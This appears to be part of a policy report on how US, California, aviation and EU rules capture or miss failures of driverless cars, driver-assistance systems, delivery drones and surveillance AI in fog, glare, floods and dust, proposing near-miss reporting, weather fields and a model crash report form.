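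NHTSA replied that federal law requires it to protect confidential business information. That is true, but a company's request for confidentiality doesn't establish that the information qualifies. The agency withholds the text until its chief counsel decides, and the public data don't show whether the chief counsel has decided.

Even without redaction, answers to the question about the design domain would provide limited information, because the form accepts only a broad answer. Waymo's domain in California includes all rain and fog, so "yes" would be correct for almost any storm there. NHTSA declined to ask for more detail, saying that this would complicate the form and that investigators can request it later.

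### The decision of May 2026

In March 2026, NHTSA invited comments on extending the collection of these reports. Most of the 14 comments it received supported an extension but asked for changes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published on 26 May, the agency kept the order unchanged.

#### Near misses

NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because doing so would increase the burden on companies. It also wanted to concentrate on the kinds of crash that had helped its investigations most. After reviewing thousands of reports since 2021, it had found that minor collisions were less likely to lead to useful action.

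That experience is relevant to minor collisions but has little bearing on near misses, which the order has never covered. A car that drives into a flood without hitting anything may have a much more dangerous defect than one that dents another car while parking.

The argument about burden is stronger. NHTSA estimates that companies will file 9,574 reports and updates a year, at about two hours each, for a total of 19,208 hours, or an average of 175 hours for each of the 110 companies. Nobody knows how many near misses there are for every report, but if there were ten, and each also took two hours to report, the average would rise to about 1,900 hours, or roughly one full-time employee per company. The largest fleets would do most of this work, and the cost to them would be substantial but hardly prohibitive.

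NHTSA also pointed out that it has other sources, including owner complaints and press reports, and can ask for more information once it suspects a problem. Those sources work best for failures that somebody notices. A driver who takes over in fog may not realise that the system had failed to detect the car ahead.

#### Minor crashes and mileage

In *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), the association, which represents state licensing agencies, worried about minor crashes. It argued that a pattern of low-speed failures can be an early sign of a defect, and that a driverless car may be at fault for failing to avoid a vehicle that hits it.

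Under the order, a monthly report is due if the damage exceeds $1,000 or if the driverless car was the striking or only vehicle. The association wrote that both conditions must be met, and so overstated how many crashes the order now omits. It omits only those in which another vehicle hits the driverless car and the damage is $1,000 or less. The association also requested a field for the design domain, which the form already has.

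IIHS made the opposite complaint, that the data contain too many trivial events. In a study of Level 4 vehicles, it excluded a quarter of the separate incidents because they were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or involved a human driver. It excluded 78% of the rest as less serious than the crashes people typically report to the police, which left about one incident in six.

These two requests conflict less than they seem to. A researcher comparing robotaxis with human drivers needs data on crashes of similar severity, while an engineer looking for a defect can learn from a minor collision. IIHS itself suggested a simpler reporting form for minor events.

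IIHS also wanted companies to report their monthly mileage by location. NHTSA refused, saying the order was meant to provide early warning, not to compare technologies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) agree in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the order's data can provide early warning but can't be used alone to compare technologies. But even an early warning is hard to interpret without the mileage.

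#### Notice

Consumer Reports proposed that manufacturers able to receive data from their cars be required to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, noting that it already covers information from any source and in any form. This does not answer the objection, because the definition covers everything a company receives but does not require it to find out more, and Ford's cars were not sending the relevant data.

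#### A permanent rule

The order expires in April 2028, three years after its issue. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, but in May 2026 the agency was still describing what would happen "if a proposed rule is published", and it does not appear to have published one since. The project is already late. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a law firm alert, describes an earlier plan to propose the rule before April 2026, when the order was then due to expire.

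Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes a separate federal project on how driverless cars should behave on the road. Such rules could affect how a car responds to floodwater, but they would not necessarily require anyone to report a bad response.

### A stranded car and a near miss

Under the order, a crash is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A vehicle can also be involved in a crash without touching anything, if its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed to the impact.

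A car that drives into floodwater and stalls has not hit a road user or, on an ordinary reading, property. Even if the water ruins the car, damage without an impact does not make the incident reportable. So the Waymo that got stuck in Atlanta with a passenger inside probably did not have a reportable crash. The Waymo that the current carried into Salado Creek may have had one, since it could easily have hit a tree or a guardrail on the way. If it did, Waymo had five days to report it, because a crew had to recover the car.

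The flood in San Antonio entered the federal record under a different rule. US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA once it decides that its product has a safety defect, even if nothing has crashed. The company filed the detailed recall report under that rule. But the company itself decides whether there is a defect, and the earlier stranding in the same city had not led to a recall.

The outcome also determines whether a failure in glare leaves a record. Suppose a Tesla on FSD is driving into low sun towards a stopped car it has not detected.

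- If the driver brakes in time, there is no impact and Tesla has nothing to report.
- If the driver swerves and scrapes a guardrail, there is a crash. Tesla still need not report it, unless an airbag deploys or somebody goes to hospital. The operator of a driverless taxi would have to report the same scrape.
- If the driver swerves and another car crashes as a result, injuring someone badly enough to need hospital treatment, Tesla must report within five days, even though its own car touched nothing.

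The perception failure is the same whether it ends in a severe crash or a near miss. NHTSA's crash-reporting order works fairly well for severe crashes, since it supplied seven of the nine cases in the agency's investigation of FSD. The manufacturer's engineers are the people who could learn most from near misses, but they see only those that the car records and sends back.

### California

California once had something close to a near-miss rule. Companies testing autonomous vehicles on its public roads had to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning any time the system gave up control or the test driver took over for safety. If a test driver braked for a car hidden by glare, the company would normally have had to report it.

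Lin and colleagues explain that these reports were hard to compare because each company chose its own roads, vehicles and test strategy. A company that tested in fog would report more disengagements than one that tested only in sunny weather. The reports also left out tests in other states and on private land, and the scheme never covered Level 2 cars sold to the public.

California has since adopted regulations that require more than disengagement reports. Companies must also report collisions, certain system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. This should include a driverless car that stalls in a flooded San Francisco street without hitting anything. The federal order does not require a report of the same event in Atlanta.

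Whether a failure must be reported depends largely on what counts as immobilised. The five Waymos that stopped in San Francisco fog in 2023 left by themselves as the fog cleared, so a company might classify this as a temporary stop. The collision form has a box for fog but none for glare or deep water.

### Drones

Two US agencies receive reports of drone accidents. One of them, the FAA, requires a report within ten days if a small commercial drone (under 55 pounds) seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious, or does more than $500 of damage to other property. Damage to the drone itself doesn't count, so no one has to report a $20,000 drone that crashes in an empty field in the rain.

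Amazon's MK30 is too heavy for these rules, so the company flies it under separate FAA approvals. The NTSB treats a drone crash as an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone, or if it substantially damages a drone that has an airworthiness certificate or approval. The NTSB investigated the two MK30 crashes in Oregon, although nobody was hurt, and published a probable cause for them. The form that a vehicle operator files under the Standing General Order does not include an independent finding of this kind.

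Less serious events get less attention. When an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, it damaged its propellers but landed safely, and nobody was hurt. Amazon reported the incident and the FAA opened an investigation. The NTSB declined to investigate, calling it a "non-action event", according to FLYING.

The dust problem near Phoenix would have been even easier to miss. Amazon reported no accident, so the thresholds for injury and damage did not apply, and the public learned of the problem because the company explained why it had paused deliveries. Drone operators can also report near misses voluntarily and confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

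### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, but this requirement would cover few of these cases. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

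The provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. It normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, or ten if someone has died. The American order requires a report when a crash is only alleged, before the cause has been established. That seems better suited to failures in fog or glare, where the cause may take months to establish and the provider holds most of the evidence.

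The duty to report incidents was supposed to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty has little practical effect.

Even then, it will not cover cars or drones directly, because the Act leaves them to the EU's existing laws on vehicles and aviation. European approval rules for automated vehicles already include reporting duties. Among surveillance systems, remote face recognition is on the list of sensitive uses. A gun detector like Omnilert's probably is not on the list, because it recognises objects rather than people, even though a false alarm can lead police to detain a child.

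### Which cases each regime would capture

The table assumes that each case happened today in a place where the regime applies, and that the EU's postponed rules are already in force. "Probably" marks entries that depend on how a regulator would read a definition.

| Case | Standing General Order | California's driverless-car rules | FAA or NTSB drone rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's fatal crash in sun glare, Arizona | Yes | No (Level 2) | No | No |
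| Ford BlueCruise crashes at night | Yes, once Ford hears of them | No (Level 2) | No | No |
| Tesla in glare, driver brakes in time | No | No (Level 2) | No | No |
| Waymo in Salado Creek | Only if it hit something | Probably | No | No |
| Waymo stuck in the Atlanta flood | Probably not | Probably | No | No |
| Five Waymos stopped in San Francisco fog | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Amazon drones in Oregon | No | No | Yes | No |
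| Amazon drones in dust near Phoenix | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Drones lost in the wind over Melbourne | No | No | Only if they hurt someone or damaged other property | No |
| Gun alert at Kenwood High School | No | No | No | Probably not |
| False ShotSpotter alerts in New York | No | No | No | Probably not |

### Press reports and voluntary databases

For surveillance systems, the public record depends on someone complaining, suing or ordering an audit, as happened with Omnilert in Maryland and ShotSpotter in New York. A school district elsewhere that buys the same software does not have to publish how many alerts it receives or how many are false.

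Voluntary databases collect some of the failures that official systems miss. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone and links each incident to published reports. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically, and The Machine Record compiles a register from press reports. Each covers cars, drones and cameras together, which no regulator does.

Incident databases also repeat doubtful claims from their sources, such as the one about rain in the OECD's entry on the Oregon drone crashes. The number of entries is a poor measure of risk because a well-known company in a large city attracts more reporters than a security contractor in a small town.

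Journalists also favour failures with a victim or a good video. If the principal at Kenwood had noticed that the alert had been cancelled, the mistake would have stayed in the school system's own records, along with the many other alerts that turned out not to need police.

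## How could reporting catch these failures earlier?

NHTSA did not start investigating FSD in poor visibility until almost eleven months after the fatal crash in Arizona. Each delay can be measured from the dates in NHTSA's files.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | 28 November 2023 | |
| Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA | 27 June 2024 | 212 |
| NHTSA opens an investigation | 17 October 2024 | 112 |
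| NHTSA upgrades the investigation | 18 March 2026 | 517 |

Reporting rules could have prevented most of the 212-day delay before Tesla reported the crash. According to Claims Journal (2025), companies generally had to report a crash within one or five days of receiving notice of it. The public record does not show whether Tesla learned of the crash only at the end of June 2024 or reported it late.

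In its audit of Tesla's reporting, NHTSA asked when the company first received notice of each of more than 100 crashes. At least one of them is also among the nine crashes in the FSD investigation. Tesla blamed the late reports on a data collection problem that it says it has fixed.

Better rules could also have shortened the 112 days before the investigation opened, since NHTSA had four crash reports by then and may have been waiting for a pattern. They would have had less effect on the next 517 days, because investigators need time to obtain and test evidence. But in July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for the time, coordinates, software version and driver alerts for each crash. Fuller first reports would have given investigators much of this information.

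### Making sure the company knows

The Arizona police knew about the crash the same evening. They later said the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes, according to ABC 17 News. If police told the manufacturer about every fatal crash involving a car with Level 2 automation, the company could check within days whether the system had been on.

As a more direct solution, the NTSB (2026) recommended requiring new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of reportable crashes. It found that the data Ford's cars already sent did not even include airbag deployments. Similar technology is already in use in the European Union, where since 2018 new car models have had to call the emergency services automatically after a serious crash.

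Automatic notification can fail in the worst crashes. Senator Markey's office (2026) points out that Tesla's system receives no data if a crash disables the car's communications, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by investigating whenever a car stops transmitting while driving with its driving system on and does not reconnect within a day. Most cars that had only driven out of signal range would reconnect before then.

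Waymo has fewer of these problems because it owns and monitors its fleet. It restricted the whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood and decided on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA.

Comparing those four days with Tesla's delays makes Waymo look somewhat faster than it was, because its cars had got stuck in floodwater before. The recall took about seven months if counted from the Phoenix storm of the previous September. Monitoring a fleet lets a company learn of a failure quickly, but its staff still have to recognise a stranded car as evidence of a defect.

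### How much sooner near misses would show a pattern

NHTSA opened its investigation based on four crashes, so the time needed to collect four reports is a reasonable measure of how quickly a reporting system works. In an example with invented figures, a driving system has 0.5 crashes a month in poor visibility and twenty near misses for every crash. A near miss might be a driver braking hard for a stationary car that the software had not detected.

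The expected wait for four reports is four divided by the number of reports per month:

- crashes only: 4 / 0.5 = 8 months
- crashes and near misses: 4 / (0.5 + 10) ≈ 0.38 months, or about 12 days.

The actual wait varies by chance. If the events are independent, the fourth crash would come after 2.7 to 15.5 months and the fourth report of either kind after 4 to 22 days, each with 90% probability.

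These figures include no reporting delay. The next table adds a delay of either five days or 212 days, as in the Arizona case.

| Delay before each report | Crashes only | Crashes and near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 248 days | 17 days |
| 212 days | 455 days | 224 days |

Near-miss reports lose most of their value if they arrive seven months late. If crashes are rare, even prompt crash reports can take a long time to reveal a failure.

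Companies would not record every near miss, but even if they recorded only one in ten, the fourth report would arrive after about 81 days, three times as fast as with crashes alone. Four near misses are weaker evidence than four crashes, so a regulator might want more reports before acting. If companies reported every near miss, the regulator would have 20 reports after about two months.

#### Avoiding a flood of reports

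NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports partly because of the burden on companies. That burden depends on how a near miss is defined. At the agency's estimate of two hours per report, the ten near misses a month in the example would take 20 hours a month to report. But if companies had to report every episode of hard braking, a large fleet with 1,000 episodes a day would need 250 people working full time on reports.

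It would make more sense for software to count all hard braking and for engineers to write up only the events that meet a narrow test. That test could combine hard braking or a sudden takeover by the driver with outside evidence of fog, dust or a low sun. It cannot depend on the car recognising poor visibility, because FSD failed to do that in the crashes under investigation. Engineers could then replay the recording to check whether the driving software had missed something.

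This would still miss some failures. If the driver changes lanes early, before the software detects the stopped car ahead, there may be no hard braking to record. Companies could look for these cases by checking whether objects were in view for several seconds before the car detected them.

Broader reporting has public support. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a survey in which 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions or other incidents in which their self-driving vehicles jeopardise safety. Senator Markey's office also wants reports of events without a crash, such as sudden stops and driverless cars blocking emergency vehicles.

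### What aviation learned from near misses

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century, starting after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

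The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove identifying details from reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

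Pilots voluntarily reported close encounters with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport years before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. After the collision, the NTSB examined voluntary reports and FAA data and found that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had left the helicopter route in place even though the danger was well documented.

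The reports also have known biases. Pilots choose what to report, and the waiver gives them a particular reason to report violations that someone may have noticed. NASA does not verify most of the accounts and warns that its counts show only the minimum number of events. A rise in reports may reflect more danger or just more willingness to report.

A vivid report can also point to the wrong cause. In November 2018, two US crews each reported that their Boeing 737 MAX had pitched nose-down soon after they engaged the autopilot. They had probably experienced something other than the flight-control software problem implicated in the two fatal MAX crashes, because that software operates only when the autopilot is off. After the second crash, in March 2019, their reports nonetheless looked like missed warnings about the software.

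#### Adapting the system to cars

Confidential reports would work less well for driver assistance, because drivers cannot report a failure they don't notice, such as the software missing a car. Airlines' monitoring of flight recorder data is a closer model. It finds events such as unstable landings on ordinary flights, whether or not the crew reports them. The FAA generally does not use data from approved programmes to punish pilots or airlines.

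Car companies would want similar protection because a record of near misses could help someone sue them. The daughter of the woman who died in Arizona sued both Tesla and the driver, Transport Topics reported. US law already bars the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, although people can use the facts its investigators gathered. Congress could treat near-miss reports the same way.

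Protection for near-miss reports should not cover the original recordings or excuse a company that leaves a known defect in place. Otherwise, a company could avoid the consequences of not fixing a defect by filing a report about it.

### Fields for sun, rain and visibility

NHTSA rejected more detailed fields for road and scene conditions in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), partly because companies can describe anything relevant in the narrative. But the public will not learn about glare that a company mentions only in a redacted narrative.

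Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise a similar concern about the federal records of those crashes. Keeping the weather secret is hard to justify, because conditions such as the height of the sun reveal nothing about a company's software. There is a better case for keeping the software version confidential, but NHTSA could publish a code in its place. Outsiders could then see whether several crashes involved the same version without learning which one it was.

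Three extra fields would cover many of the conditions in this report:

- **Sun angle.** On a level road, the angle θ between the car's direction of travel and the sun follows from cos θ = cos h · cos(A − ψ), where h is the sun's height above the horizon, A its compass bearing and ψ the car's heading.
- **Rain rate**, in millimetres per hour, from a rain gauge or weather radar.
- **Visibility**, in metres, from a weather station or an estimate based on the car's own images.

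Each entry should include its source and, if the source is a weather station, its distance from the incident. A measurement from an airport 30 km away may miss a patch of fog. Sun angle alone can't establish that there was glare, because a cloud or a hill may have blocked the light. The share of saturated pixels in the front camera's image would show more directly whether glare had affected it.

#### Matching crashes to weather records

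NHTSA could fill in much of this itself. For each crash, a program could calculate the sun's position and look up the nearest weather records. The agency could run the program on the thousands of reports it already has, at no cost to the companies. It could also publish the sun angle without revealing the exact date.

The times have to be right, however. NHTSA dates the Arizona crash a day later than the police do, possibly because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which computer logs often use, though nobody has confirmed this. A program that treated UTC as local time would place the crash in the middle of the night and rule out glare. If it combined NHTSA's date with the police's time, it would get the sun's position almost right but use the wrong day's weather.

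Matching also lets NHTSA test for glare without mileage data. Suppose the agency finds 45 crashes in which the car was driving towards a low sun and 15 in which it was driving directly away. If traffic in both directions was about equal, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 times. The sun also dazzles human drivers, so the agency would have to exclude crashes that another driver caused. This test does not work for fog, which is equally thick in both directions.

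### Mileage by condition

The regulator still needs to know how many miles the vehicles drove in fog and in rain. With those figures, even a few crashes can be informative. For example, a fleet might have four crashes in fog over a distance in which it averages one in clear weather. If fog didn't raise the crash rate, four or more crashes would happen only about 2% of the time.

Companies could calculate these distances by applying the same weather matching to the routes their cars record. Lin and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must also count the same outcomes on similar roads and in similar conditions. They cite a study of 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles as an example of the analysis that mileage data allows, but note that the operators with the best data also have an interest in the result. Independent researchers should therefore be able to check the calculation.

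Mileage reporting has made little progress at the federal level. In 2026 the NTSB closed its 2017 request for manufacturers to report mileage, marking NHTSA's response unacceptable. The NTSB's new recommendations ask for recordings of driver alerts and system faults, but not for mileage.

A separate federal plan might bring the idea back. The White House budget office (OMB) lists a planned NHTSA rule that would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes" for automated driving systems. Those metrics could include mileage by weather, but the rule would not cover Level 2 systems such as FSD.

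Companies may object that mileage reveals how fast their business is growing. NHTSA could meet that objection by collecting the figures each month, letting its investigators use them right away, and publishing them six months later.

### Warning other companies

The TWA crash also shows the limits of a company learning only from its own mistakes. US airlines now pool safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which removes details that identify the airline. Car companies could similarly share the condition that caused a failure and how the car responded, without sharing code.

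Companies can already learn about some of each other's failures from recall reports. Any competitor could read Waymo's report on the flood recall and test its own cars for the same fault. But the report gave no cause and omitted the earlier strandings. A confidential exchange might encourage companies to say more, and to say it before they decide on a recall.

Companies that compete on safety may be reluctant to help rivals avoid the mistakes they have made. Anonymous reporting would also be difficult because there are only a few large driverless fleets, so others in the industry would know which company's taxi had flooded in San Antonio. A legal duty to share information about serious hazards would therefore probably work better than voluntary sharing.

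Schools have less reason than vendors to hide failures from one another, because they do not compete to sell gun detectors. If districts shared a log of cancelled alerts that recorded the time, the lighting and what the reviewers saw, they could find out whether false alarms increase at dusk or in winter. Drone operators could share reports of false altitude readings in rain or dust, even when the drone lands safely.

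### A model report form

The form below uses the fatal Arizona crash as an example. The report number comes from *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) Crashes Investigated After Fatality*, and the sun's position is calculated for 5:05 p.m. at Rimrock. Tesla may already have given NHTSA some of the entries marked "not public".

| Field | Entry | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Report number | 13781-8004 | NHTSA |
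| Vehicle and system | 2021 Tesla Model Y, FSD (Level 2) | Tesla |
| Software version | Not public | Tesla |
| Local date and time | 27 November 2023, just after 5 p.m. | Police |
| Date and time in UTC | 28 November 2023, just after midnight | Calculated |
| Place | Interstate 17, Rimrock, Arizona | Police |
| Date and source of the company's notice | Not public | Tesla |
| Date of report | 27 June 2024 | NHTSA |
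| Outcome | One pedestrian killed, one stationary vehicle hit | Police |
| Sun's position | About 2° above the horizon, in the west-southwest | Calculated |
| Angle between the car's heading and the sun | Not public | Tesla, from the car's heading |
| Rain rate and visibility | Not yet matched | Weather records |
| Saturated share of the front camera's image | Not public | Tesla |
| When the system detected the stationary vehicle and the pedestrian | Not public | Tesla |
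| Alerts about poor visibility, and seconds from the last one to impact | Not public | Tesla |
| Driver's response | Not public | Tesla |
| Speed at impact | Not public | Tesla |
| Miles driven by the fleet with FSD on in low sun that month | Not public | Tesla |
| Missing data, and the reason | Not public | Tesla |
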